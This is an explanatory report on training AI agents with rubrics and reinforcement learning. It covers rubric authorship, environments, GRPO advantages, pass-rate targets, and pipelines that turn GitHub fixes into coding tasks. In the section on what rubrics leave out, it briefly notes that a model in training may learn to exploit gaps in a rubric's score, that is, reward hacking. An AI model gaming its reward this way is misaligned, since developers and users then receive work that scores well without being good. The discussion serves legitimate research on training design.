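The fairest comparisons are between methods given the same information. A rubric raised the score over a plain rating by 8.1 points when neither method had a reference answer, and by 4.2 points when both did. Adding a reference answer raised the score about as much as adding a rubric, although the paper emphasises format. The test also uses rubrics, which favours models trained on them. But in a separate experiment, training with rubrics beat training with plain ratings by up to 7%, in relative terms, on a multiple-choice science test, where no judge scores the style of an answer.

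In these runs the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. That worked better overall than adding up the criteria with fixed weights, which were easier to inspect but hard to set well. Labelling criteria by importance didn't help. A model trained without the labels scored 38.8%, against 37.2% with them. Models had written those rubrics, so weights set by experts might be more useful. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Using one list of general criteria for every prompt did worse than writing a rubric for each prompt.

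### Who has to write the rubric

Foody says people must write the rubrics because a model can't reliably list its own mistakes, but he allows several exceptions. Mathematics has clear right answers, and some coding tasks don't need a human author. In cyber defence, an attacking agent can test a defending one. A weaker model can also learn from tasks that a stronger one writes. His claim is therefore mainly about improving the best models.

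Experiments on close decisions support him. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers, many chosen because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Judges that wrote their own criteria picked the better answer about 58% of the time, and human criteria raised this by 27 points. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. GPT-5.4 was right 61.1% of the time without a rubric and 60.3% with its own. The open model GPT-OSS-120B was right 59.0% of the time with its own criteria and 83.1% with human ones, so it could apply good criteria that it failed to come up with itself. Models tended to list qualities of any good answer, such as clarity, whereas people named the detail that separated the two answers. The gap between human and model criteria would presumably be smaller on ordinary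 pairs, which are easier to tell apart.

Sun and colleagues then closed most of the gap without asking anyone to write a rubric. They took about 37,000 human preference comparisons from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 and had a model propose criteria that would separate each winner from its loser. A small network learned which criteria suit which prompts, and the process repeated on the pairs it still got wrong. With the resulting criteria, the same open model reached 82.8%, but on safety questions it scored 83.8%, against 92.5% with human rubrics. The criteria still came from human judgement, but people only had to compare answers, which takes less work than writing rubrics. Some of the test pairs also came from HelpSteer3, so the test was close to the training data, although the researchers removed overlapping text.

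Documents can supply the missing knowledge too. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) built tasks for agents that search for sources and write reports. It started with the evidence, whereas the usual method starts with a question and asks a model what a good answer would contain. A model took a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers, retrieved documents, and split the topic into narrower questions that the documents could answer. The narrowest questions became the criteria, and the model combined the same material into the prompt, so the rubric covered only things that were requested in the prompt and supported by the sources. A second model then checked the results and revised most of them. This produced 9,064 tasks, with an average of seven criteria each, without expert annotation.

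To test the rubrics, they made a corrupted copy of each of 750 reports by changing three to five facts. Evidence-based rubrics scored the original higher than the copy 93.9% of the time, compared with 86.8% for rubrics based on the question and a search. The researchers also trained a model with 8 billion weights, first to imitate a stronger model's work on 200 tasks and then by reinforcement learning with the rubrics. Imitation produced most of the improvement, raising the model's average on three research benchmarks from 40.6 to 60.8. Reinforcement learning raised it further to 68.3. The source of the criteria also mattered. In shorter runs with the same prompts, evidence-based rubrics led to an average of 67.1, compared with 64.8 for rubrics written from the prompt alone.

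This shows that experts aren't necessary when the answer is in documents and the learner is weaker than its teachers. It doesn't refute Foody, because DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1, which wrote and checked the tasks, are much stronger than the model they taught. The same applies to the model-written medical rubrics that slightly outperformed the physicians' rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment. Neither study had a leading model learn from rubrics it wrote itself. Zhu and colleagues also warn that their sources may not support clinical, legal or private company research, which is much of the work developers hire professionals to do.

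In practice, a model may draft a rubric for experts to edit. Tkachenko and colleagues, from the data vendor Handshake AI, had a model write five rubrics for each task, choose the one that best separated a strong model's answers from a weak one's, and then add and remove criteria. The resulting scores ranked eight models' answers only loosely as expert rubrics did, with an average correlation of 0.43, where 1 means the same order. Two experts' rubrics wouldn't produce identical rankings either, so the realistic maximum is below 1. Training on the model's rubrics still raised a small model's score on physicians' criteria by a relative 20.5%. The researchers recommend that experts always review the drafts. Handshake AI supplies experts, so it stands to gain from this advice, but the advice is also consistent with their results.

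### What a rubric leaves out

Even a careful expert can't put everything that matters into a rubric. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 lawyers to assess a model's answers to 30 legal tasks, written at three intended levels of quality. For some tasks the lawyers scored answers with expert rubrics, and for others they chose the better of two answers. Their choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended quality order, compared with 0.15 for the rubric scores. Choosing also took less time, 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7. The researchers suggest that lawyers can recognise persuasive force and strategic judgement without being able to list in advance what they consist of.

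That large difference comes from pooling many lawyers' judgements. Individual choices favoured the better answer 67% of the time, and individual rubrics 54%. The better answers were also longer, and a follow-up that reversed the lengths suggested that about two-thirds of the choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, adds that prompting had changed every aspect of quality together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are good at detecting those differences. The experiment is reasonable evidence that rubrics miss some of what lawyers value, but not that training on preferences would produce better legal work.

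Ambiguous questions are also hard to grade with a rubric, because most readers are supposed to mark a criterion the same way. The senior reviewers for Zhang and colleagues removed items they found subjective, which makes grading more reliable but also removes questions on which competent people disagree. In the buyout, for example, a banker might doubt that anyone would pay $700 million for the company. A rubric can include credit for raising that doubt, and Akyürek and colleagues have a category for handling uncertainty. But it is hard to write a criterion for whether the doubt is justified if two experienced bankers would answer differently.

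A rubric can also miss a mistake that nobody foresaw. Suppose the agent gets every figure in the buyout right, then advises the fund to pay itself a dividend that the loan agreement forbids. It still meets all five criteria and earns a reward of 1. Experts can add negative criteria for errors they expect, but errors are hard to predict. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written warnings about likely pitfalls from their rubrics, the trained model's score didn't change. They suspect that predicting a model's worst mistakes takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

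Tkachenko and colleagues search for such gaps by having a model write deliberately bad answers. A separate reviewer, which doesn't see the rubric, lists each answer's defects, and any that the rubric misses become new criteria. This raised the average correlation with expert rubrics from 0.36 to 0.39. The method finds only errors that a model can already produce and recognise. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the score is only a proxy for quality, so a model in training may learn to exploit any remaining gaps.

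## Training environments and how a model learns in them

A rubric can score a finished valuation, but a model also needs an environment in which to produce one, with files to open, a spreadsheet program to work in, and a clean copy to return to after a failed attempt. The model learns from comparisons between its attempts at the same task, so developers need tasks that it solves only some of the time.

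### Environment, task, world and grader

An environment is the software setting in which a model acts, made up of files, applications and tools, and their current state. When the model saves a workbook or sends an email, the state changes, and the next action starts from the new state. A task adds a prompt, a starting state and a grader, which can be a test suite, a comparison with a known answer, or a model applying a rubric. A world is the documents, messages and data of one simulated company or project, and several tasks can share it.

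For the valuation, the world might be the accounts, emails and meeting notes of one fictional manufacturer. Valuing the manufacturer is one task, and finding a mistake in last year's valuation could be another.

Sources differ on what counts as part of an environment. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) define an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. In their definition, a task adds the reward, the starting states, a discount on later rewards and a time limit. They note that the standard literature often calls the whole combination the environment. Barber and Denain explain that in this classical usage, the reward belongs to the environment and a task is only a starting state. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSched*, also count the grader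 as part of the environment. Some people use the word for a single container with one task in it, so a claim to have built 1,000 environments could mean 1,000 simulated companies or 1,000 bug-fixing tasks.

### What the model acts on

Coding environments usually contain a repository, which is a project's source files and their history. A typical task starts from a version with a known bug. The model reads and edits files and runs commands, then the grader runs the project's tests. Preparing another version takes fairly little work, so a coding environment often holds just one task.

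A cloned website or application takes more work to build, but one clone can support hundreds of tasks. Barber and Denain describe a copy of Airbnb in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. The model receives a structured description of each page and responds by clicking or typing. The copy has to behave like the original, and one researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many suppliers use AI to write clones, which turn out buggy and useless for training.

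With a tool interface, the model calls functions instead of using a screen. To move a customer's reservation, it might call one function to retrieve the booking, another to check availability and a third to change the date, while following the company's rules. The functions read and update a database, and the grader can inspect the final records. *EnvSched* uses a pool of 2,550 tasks across 51 such environments.

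A simulated company can combine all of these in one world. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Mercor's Brendan Foody describes a legal example in which lawyers from large firms wrote a scenario based on a real project and outlined every message and file in its data room, down to the file sizes. Models helped write the documents, which Mercor loaded into a clone of Google Workspace. In one task, the model has to work out a tanker company's maximum liability under a petroleum law by finding the relevant facts among everything else in the data room.

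### One training step

*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) divides a training system into the environment, a generator that runs the model, and a trainer that adjusts the weights. A step begins with a batch of tasks, often 32. For each task, the system starts 8 or 16 identical copies of the environment, each isolated in its own sandbox. The model attempts the task once in every copy, and because it picks tokens partly at random, the attempts take different paths. The grader scores each attempt, the trainer uses the scores to make a small change to the weights, and the generator loads the new weights. The system then discards the used copies so that no later attempt starts with a workbook spoiled by an earlier one.

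The number of rollouts grows quickly. *ProgAgent* (2026), which trained models to coordinate tools, made 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks in every training step, or 76,800 rollouts over 150 steps. *SCALECUA* (2026) ran 600 virtual machines at once to train agents that operate a computer. One team working with Chen and colleagues exceeded its account's limits when it tried to run 960 sandboxes at once, so some failed to start and others took an hour.

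Slow attempts are another problem because a group isn't complete until every attempt ends. *Maco-RL* (2026) allowed each coding attempt up to 150 actions and one hour. Once 80% of a group's attempts had finished, the system stopped any attempt still running after 40 minutes, which may have cut off some slow but promising work.

Other systems pause slow attempts and resume them after the weights have changed. The updated model then continues from half-finished edits that it might never have made itself, and its score partly depends on the older model's decisions. Chen and colleagues suspect this contributed to a low success rate in one of their runs.

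### From scores to weights

The trainer needs to know whether a score is good for that particular task. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, typically estimates this with a second network about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses the model's other attempts at the same task instead. If $G$ attempts earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

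$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}.$$

This version of the standard deviation $\sigma$ follows *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Suppose the model attempts the valuation 16 times and succeeds twice, earning 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The mean is $2/16=0.125$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125\times0.875}=0.331$. So

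$$A_{\text{success}}=\frac{1-0.125}{0.331}=+2.65,\qquad A_{\text{failure}}=\frac{0-0.125}{0.331}=-0.38.$$

The two successes push the model strongly towards what it did in them, and the 14 failures each push it weakly away. The advantages always sum to zero.

Every token that the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. The trainer then adjusts the weights to maximise

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}.$$

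Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps that ratio within set limits. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, once a token in a successful attempt has become 20% more probable, making it more probable still does not increase the objective. This prevents one batch from changing the model too much. The last term penalizes drift from a reference model, as in RLHF.

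GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if an attempt reads the accounts correctly and then subtracts the wrong debt, GRPO discourages both steps. Reading the accounts correctly should appear more often in successes than in failures, so GRPO should encourage it overall across many groups, but that takes a lot of rollouts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that dividing by the standard deviation also creates a bias towards questions that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. For example, a lone success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of 3.87, while each success in an even split gets only 1.

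### Why a task must be hard but not too hard

If all 16 attempts pass, or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The 16 rollouts still use compute, but the task contributes nothing to the update beyond the drift penalty.

In practice, a model's attempts at the same task often all succeed or all fail. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) examined 698 groups of attempts at coding tasks and found both successes and failures in only 44.8% of them, even though the researchers had chosen tasks with at least one success and one failure across several tool setups. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, the model solved 55% of the problems on every attempt. The average reward stayed flat, and the trainer spent 74% of its time waiting for usable rollouts.

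Training can also fail to start, because reinforcement learning needs some attempts to earn more than others. *Priced, not passed* (2026) tried to train a model with 8 billion weights to audit company accounts. In a small reinforcement learning trial, all four attempts at each of four simulated cases earned identical rewards, whether training began from the original model or from one fine-tuned on worked examples. A later fine-tuned version reported no problems in any of five test cases. Fine-tuning on worked examples is meant to give a model enough skill for reinforcement learning to build on, but here it removed the variety that reinforcement learning needs.

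The chance of a useful group follows from the pass rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{mixed group})=1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
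| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 94% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% | 96% | 99.9% |

At a 2% pass rate, the model almost never passes every time, so these figures are also the chances of at least one success. Rubrics that give partial credit relax this requirement.

The 18 people who answered Barber and Denain's questions had arrived at similar rules. Several wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task the model never solves may be impossible, unless another expert has solved it without seeing the answer. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody suggests a higher pass rate, where the model ideally fails on its first try but succeeds once or twice in 16.

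One interviewee suggested retiring a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, probably because the model has less left to learn from it and would learn more from the same number of rollouts on a harder task. The formula doesn't explain this rule, since 16 attempts at such a task still give mixed results 99.7% of the time.

Interviewees also wanted a smooth spread of difficulty, with pass rates of 0% on some tasks, 5% on others and 30% on others, and enough overlap in skills that progress on easier tasks makes harder ones solvable. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) provides some evidence that this can happen. A small model failed each of 40 simulated household tasks in all 64 initial trials. After training on other tasks with a form of GRPO, it solved 27 of the 40 at least once in four tries. After training with a modified method, it solved 36. The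 model may already have been able to solve some of the 40 occasionally, since a task with a 2% pass rate has a 27% chance of producing no success in 64 trials.

The easier tasks also help the model keep the skills it already has. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, trained a model only on problems it had failed 128 times in a row, and the model became much worse at easy ones. Mixing in easy problems largely prevented this, with a small loss on the hard ones.

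Developers have several ways to keep tasks in the useful range. *ProgAgent* kept only tasks that a strong model solved at least once in eight attempts but less than 80% of the time. It then trained much smaller models, so some of those tasks may have been too hard for them. A filter applied before training also goes out of date as the model improves. *ReToolSQL* (2026) instead filtered at every step, drawing up to 12 times as many database questions as it needed, running 16 attempts at each and training only on questions with both successful and failed attempts. This reduces the computation spent on training updates but not on generating attempts, so it would be wasteful for office tasks that take an hour.

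New tasks can also replace the ones a model has mastered. In *SENTINEL* (2026), an automated system analyzed a customer service agent's failures and generated new tasks from them. The agent's pass rate rose to about 85% on the original retail tasks but stayed closer to 50% on the generated ones. At 50%, a group of attempts is most likely to include both passes and failures.

### More tasks or more attempts

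A developer with a fixed budget can run more attempts at each task, include more tasks in each step or train for more steps. Cheng and colleagues compared these options using about 120,000 GPU-hours, mostly on mathematics problems. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off, reaching 512 on an easy set of 6,000 problems and 256 with 500 problems. More attempts helped partly by spreading improvement more evenly across problems, since training on one problem can undo progress on another.

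Cheng and colleagues found that smaller groups of attempts gave better average scores on hard problems. With larger groups, many of the extra attempts went to problems that the model still couldn't solve, and it did better with more frequent updates on problems where it already had some success. Larger groups were better for increasing the number of hard problems that it could solve at least once in four tries. The right group size therefore depends on whether the developer wants the model to solve new kinds of problem or to become more reliable at familiar ones.

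Groups don't have to be the same size. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that solves one question on its second try and another on its tenth. Eight attempts at each would teach it nothing about the harder question, whereas four at the easier one and twelve at the harder one would produce mixed results on both. The paper's method assigns each attempt to a question after seeing the earlier results. It beat ordinary GRPO in all 14 comparisons, by 0.2 to 11.2 percentage points, although the researchers had used the same test sets to choose between versions of the method. The questions had short answers, and waiting for results before starting the next attempt would add more delay when each attempt takes an hour.

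These experiments used fixed sets of problems, but a developer can also pay for new ones. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of environments, tasks and attempts separately. It measured error as $L=-\log(\text{success rate})$ and found that the part of the error that more data can remove shrinks as $D^{-\alpha}$, where $D$ is the amount of data. In mathematics and coding, $\alpha$ was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments would therefore remove about 25% of that part of the error, compared with about 16% for tasks and 7% for attempts.

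Wherever the researchers could separate the effect of new worlds from that of more variants of the same world, new worlds accounted for most of the advantage of environments. In one coding experiment that kept the total at 64 environments, training on 64 variants of a single repository gave a success rate of 18.0% on unfamiliar repositories, while training on eight variants of each of eight repositories gave 26.1%.

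The researchers also used their formulas to decide in advance how to divide a larger budget. They predicted a success rate of 51.7% for this split and measured 51.3%. Spending nearly everything on extra attempts gave 42.9%. But new worlds gave the most improvement per dollar only while each cost less than roughly $40, and a simulated company built by experts costs far more. The models were small, at 4 to 14 billion weights. The results are good evidence against running more and more attempts at the same tasks, but they don't show that an expensive world is worth its price.

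Training in a wider variety of environments doesn't always help. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) trained agents that work with images as well as text, and found that their success rate in unfamiliar environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. Each environment contributed the same number of examples, so the decline can't be explained by fewer examples per environment. The choice of environments evidently matters as well as the number.

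To meet both needs, the EnvSched scheduler fills half of each batch with tasks from the environments the model has seen least, and the other half with tasks predicted to produce mixed scores. When Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model, EnvSched gave better results after 40 steps than random selection did at any point in 120. Removing either half of the method made it less effective.

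### Training, imitation and testing

Developers use environments mainly for reinforcement learning, but also to produce demonstrations and to test models. An employee of one environment start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered requests for tests by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

The three uses call for different levels of difficulty. Imitation needs only one good attempt, so a task can supply a demonstration whether the model solves it once in 64 tries or every time. *DeepSeekMath* fine-tuned a small model on its own correct answers and got better results when those answers came from the current version of the model rather than the starting version, especially late in training.

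A test can include tasks that no model has solved, provided a person has shown that they are possible. It must also be separate from the training material. For coding, He and colleagues tested models on repositories that they had kept entirely out of training. This is stricter than holding back a few tasks from an environment used in training, where the model may already have learned which folder holds the accounts.

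### Long tasks and simulated colleagues

In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody says that most agents have no training on tasks of more than ten hours, and that Mercor wants to build tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. Mercor would profit from selling such tasks. Barber and Denain also report growing interest in longer tasks, but the person they quote on this founded an environment start-up and would also profit from selling them.

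Success becomes rarer as a task gets longer. If a model completes each stage of a project correctly 90% of the time, it will finish 20 stages without a mistake in 12% of attempts, and 50 stages in 0.5%. For the 50-stage project, 128 attempts have about a 48% chance of producing at least one success. Longer tasks also make each attempt take longer, and GRPO spreads a single score over thousands of actions.

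Scoring intermediate stages helps. He et al. found that having at least three checkable signals along the way helped as much as running 1.4 to 2.1 times as many rollouts. But someone has to decide what counts as progress halfway through a project, when a competent banker might be following any of several plans. Experts must also check that a task is possible, which is expensive if a full solution takes weeks.

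Simulated colleagues are hard to build for a different reason. A developer can have another model play a client or a manager, but that model has to stay in character for the whole project, keep track of what its character knows, and withhold some of it until the agent asks, because an agent that is told everything won't learn to ask. Foody says most people estimate that 60 or 70% of their tasks involve other people, but that only about 1% of evaluations test this. These are rough guesses, but few of the environments described so far include anyone for the agent to talk to.

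A simulated colleague who improvises also weakens the comparison between attempts that GRPO depends on. Suppose a simulated client mentions a pending lawsuit in one attempt at a valuation but not in another. The first attempt may score higher only because of that remark, and training would then reinforce everything else the agent did in it. A fixed script would make the attempts comparable, but the client could no longer answer questions the scriptwriter hadn't expected. More attempts would average out some of the luck, but each would require running a second model throughout.

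## Building environments for coding agents

A coding agent can practise much of its work without a simulated colleague, which is one reason coding environments came first. Programmers also leave unusually complete records of their work. A project's repository on the code-sharing site GitHub preserves each change to the code, often with the bug report that prompted it. A developer can run the project in a container, an isolated package with the operating system and other software it needs, and make thousands of identical copies. Many projects also include unit tests, and the programmer who fixed a bug has often written tests that can grade an agent's attempt at the same fix.

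### Turning old fixes into tasks

In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) at the cloud company Nebius turned these records into training tasks with a fully automatic pipeline. They downloaded about 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can review and merge. The pull requests were linked to issues, which are reports of bugs or missing features, and came from more than 30,000 projects, mostly written in Python, with licences that allow broad reuse.

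The pipeline first selected pull requests that the maintainers had merged, that resolved a single issue, that touched no more than 15 files, and that changed both the tests and the rest of the code. About 153,400 met these conditions. The pipeline then split each one into the new tests, which would become the grader, and the fix, which the agent in training wouldn't see.

The next step was to get old code running again. A language model read each project's documentation and set-up files and wrote an installation recipe, listing the other software to install and the command that runs the tests. If the installation failed, the model read the error messages and revised the recipe. Only 31% of the repositories ended up with a working recipe for at least one task.

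Finally, the pipeline ran the tests before and after the fix. Suppose users complain that a calendar library gives February 28 days in leap years. A programmer corrects the function and adds a test that checks that February 2024 has 29 days. This test should fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code, so programmers call it "fail-to-pass". A test that checks that January has 31 days should pass both times, so it is "pass-to-pass". The pipeline kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, every failing test passed after it, and no passing test broke. In training, the agent gets the complaint and the old code, and it succeeds if its own fix has the same effect on the tests.

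The pipeline produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, or 4.7% of the original pull requests. The first step removed about two thirds of the pull requests, since many lacked tests or didn't meet the other conditions. Of the rest, only 14% became tasks. Old projects often depend on software that no longer installs cleanly, and a test that already passes on the broken code can't show whether an agent has fixed it.

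Later pipelines use agents to save more of this material. For *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), an agent installed each project by trial and error instead of writing a recipe in advance. The pipeline ran every task three times to remove tests with unstable results, and three model judges had to agree that the issue was clear enough to work from. This process reduced 580,000 filtered candidates to 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. The researchers also released more than 120,000 tasks based on pull requests with no linked issue, using a model to write the problem descriptions.

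Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, also had an agent write tests, because many projects have too few. A second agent set up the projects, and a third wrote problem descriptions that covered whatever the tests required without revealing the fix. This produced 100,000 tasks from 6 million pull requests. Generating tests makes many more projects usable, but a model then defines what the grader accepts as correct, instead of a programmer.

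### Planting bugs in working code

A developer can also start from a project that already runs and break it. This avoids reconstructing years of old versions, and one installation can serve hundreds of tasks. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) did this with 128 Python repositories. They created bugs in several ways and kept each one that made at least one passing test fail. A model then turned each bug into a task by writing a bug report from the altered code, one of the failing tests and the error output.

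To compare the methods, they took 1,000 bugs of each main type and had a stronger model try to fix them. They then trained a small model, with 7 billion weights, on an equal number of successful fixes for each type. The last column shows how many real issues the small model then resolved in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 tasks.

| How to make the bug | Candidates that broke a test | Score after training |
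|---|---|---|
| Undo a real past change | 33.8% | 9.2% |
| Have a model rewrite a function from its description | 35.0% | 8.8% |
| Make a random edit, such as removing a loop | 40.2% | 8.6% |
| Ask a model to insert a bug | 56.0% | 5.7% |

Asking outright for a bug produced the most usable candidates but the least useful training data. The differences among the other three methods are within the margin of error, so training the small model on random edits, which cost almost nothing, worked about as well as training it on reversals of real changes. Model-written bug reports worked about as well as the originals.

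The full set of 50,137 tasks took one researcher about 20 hours of manual work. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, with 32 billion weights, on 5,016 successful repairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.8% to 40.2%. But the planted bugs are small, with a median of five changed lines, so an agent learns more about finding and repairing faults than about designing something new.

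Newer tasks are more demanding. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and its own coding model, Composer, describes a method called feature deletion, in which an agent removes a working feature from a project that has many tests. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5, released in 2026, as for Composer 2. It also selected and created harder tasks during training as the model began to solve most of the existing ones.

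### How many tasks developers use

DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks in reinforcement learning, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on its Chinese open model. This is the most exact figure from a major developer. DeepSeek mined millions of pairs of issues and pull requests and had an agent set up the projects. As in SWE-rebench's similar check, the original fix had to make at least one failing test pass and break nothing. The tasks covered at least eight programming languages. DeepSeek took the prompts from the internet, not from its users.

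Reports from 2026 give more detail about the kinds of tasks but less about their number. *MiMo-V2.6* describes five ways that Xiaomi makes coding tasks, including mining GitHub, writing detailed specifications and deriving tasks from the functions of existing programs. Xiaomi also uses public datasets and tasks licensed from data vendors. The report gives no total for these sources, but each training step used 1,568 tasks of all kinds, with 16 attempts at each. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) breaks down its tasks by type of work and says the model never trains on the same prompt twice, which implies a large supply.

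Public datasets now contain more coding tasks than DeepSeek reported using, so having many tasks probably gives a developer little advantage on its own. Private sources, difficult tasks and accurate grading are harder to copy.

### What engineers still contribute

Most GitHub tasks begin with a fairly complete description of one problem, but a working engineer has to piece the problem together from several places. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments were moving towards the tools engineers use daily: GitHub for reviewing changes, Linear for tracking tickets, and an editor for writing code. Kourabi and Patel describe environments that add the messaging program Slack, so that someone can ask the agent for a different feature halfway through a task. Engineers know which interruptions are realistic and which details a colleague would leave out. Xiaomi collects real requests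 from its employees, including some to build features and maintain old code, and has agents write the tests.

Cursor built its benchmark, CursorBench, from real sessions of its engineers with coding agents. The median task requires changing 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two common public benchmarks, yet the request is only 390 characters long, compared with at least 1,185 in those benchmarks. In one example, an engineer complains that the second and third attempts at a job succeeded but the program still reported that all three had failed. The agent gets this complaint, a pointer to the relevant code and a set of server logs full of unrelated warnings. The bug comes from a tool that translates the engineer's correct code into an older form of the language, which lets the error from the first attempt carry over into the later ones.

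Engineers also judge qualities that tests don't measure. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass, but some make better design trade-offs. A quick patch might fix the calendar for 2024 but need redoing in 2028. Developers have begun to automate this judgement too. Xiaomi uses an agent to compare solutions to the same task and reward the better ones, and Cursor gives separate rewards for coding style and communication. But someone must first decide what good style is, and then notice when a model departs from it. Cursor's researchers added rewards as new habits appeared during training, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments.

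Another job is checking that tasks are fair. A test might require a function name that isn't given in the issue, so a correct solution fails. The best-known human review of this kind produced SWE-bench Verified. According to Yang and colleagues, people labelled 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and 500 were chosen for their clearer descriptions and more reliable grading. Reviewers didn't necessarily find fault with all of the other 71%.

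*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a benchmark that lost a higher share of its tasks. More than 50 of DeepSeek's engineers supplied about 200 difficult tasks from their own work, and people wrote the scoring rubrics. Quality filtering removed about 85% of the tasks, leaving 30. The report describes the filtering only as rigorous, and some of the discarded tasks may have been too easy or too similar rather than unfair. Still, if professionals' own tasks fail this often, a developer that buys tasks should expect to discard many of them.

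Models can't yet fully replace this review. SWE-rebench trained a model on the human labels from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on labels it hadn't seen. The model predicted whether an issue was clear with 79% accuracy, slightly below the 80% achieved by giving every issue the more common label. It predicted whether the tests were fair with 67% accuracy, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common label. Xiaomi uses a more thorough method, in which a coding agent attempts each task four times and a second agent judges the solutions independently. If the second agent considers a failed solution correct, the tests may be too strict, and if it considers a passing solution wrong, they may be too lax.

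Finally, some engineers can supply code that isn't on the internet. With public code, a model may have seen the answer in pretraining, or may look up the published fix instead of writing one. A private repository avoids both problems. A developer can also collect real fixes from its history and plant new bugs in it. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring defunct start-ups to get their private repositories, though they name no examples. The evidence that vendors seek access to such code is firmer. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports that Mercor advertised for a start-up's co-founder or chief technology officer who "can authorize access to a substantial, production codebase". Mercor told the reporter that a few had accepted.

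### Training on users' reactions

If programmers use a company's product all day, the company can also learn from how they respond to its output. Cursor began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and that each accepted or rejected suggestion could serve as a training signal.

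The difficulty is that a model rewarded only for accepted suggestions would learn to make as many as possible. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and staying silent earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so the model gains by speaking only when it has more than a 25% chance of being right. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79\times1.28=1.01$) while seeing far fewer that they didn't want.

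*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar method for Cursor's Composer, which carries out whole tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model, converts the users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs the new version on CursorBench and other tests, and releases it unless the results are significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with live users, the agent's edits survived in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses arrived 10.3% faster.

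These improvements are small, but the model had already trained in simulated environments. The method mainly replaces the simulated user and the paid raters who compare answers. Replacing the simulated user may matter more, since the researchers find a computer much easier to simulate than its user.

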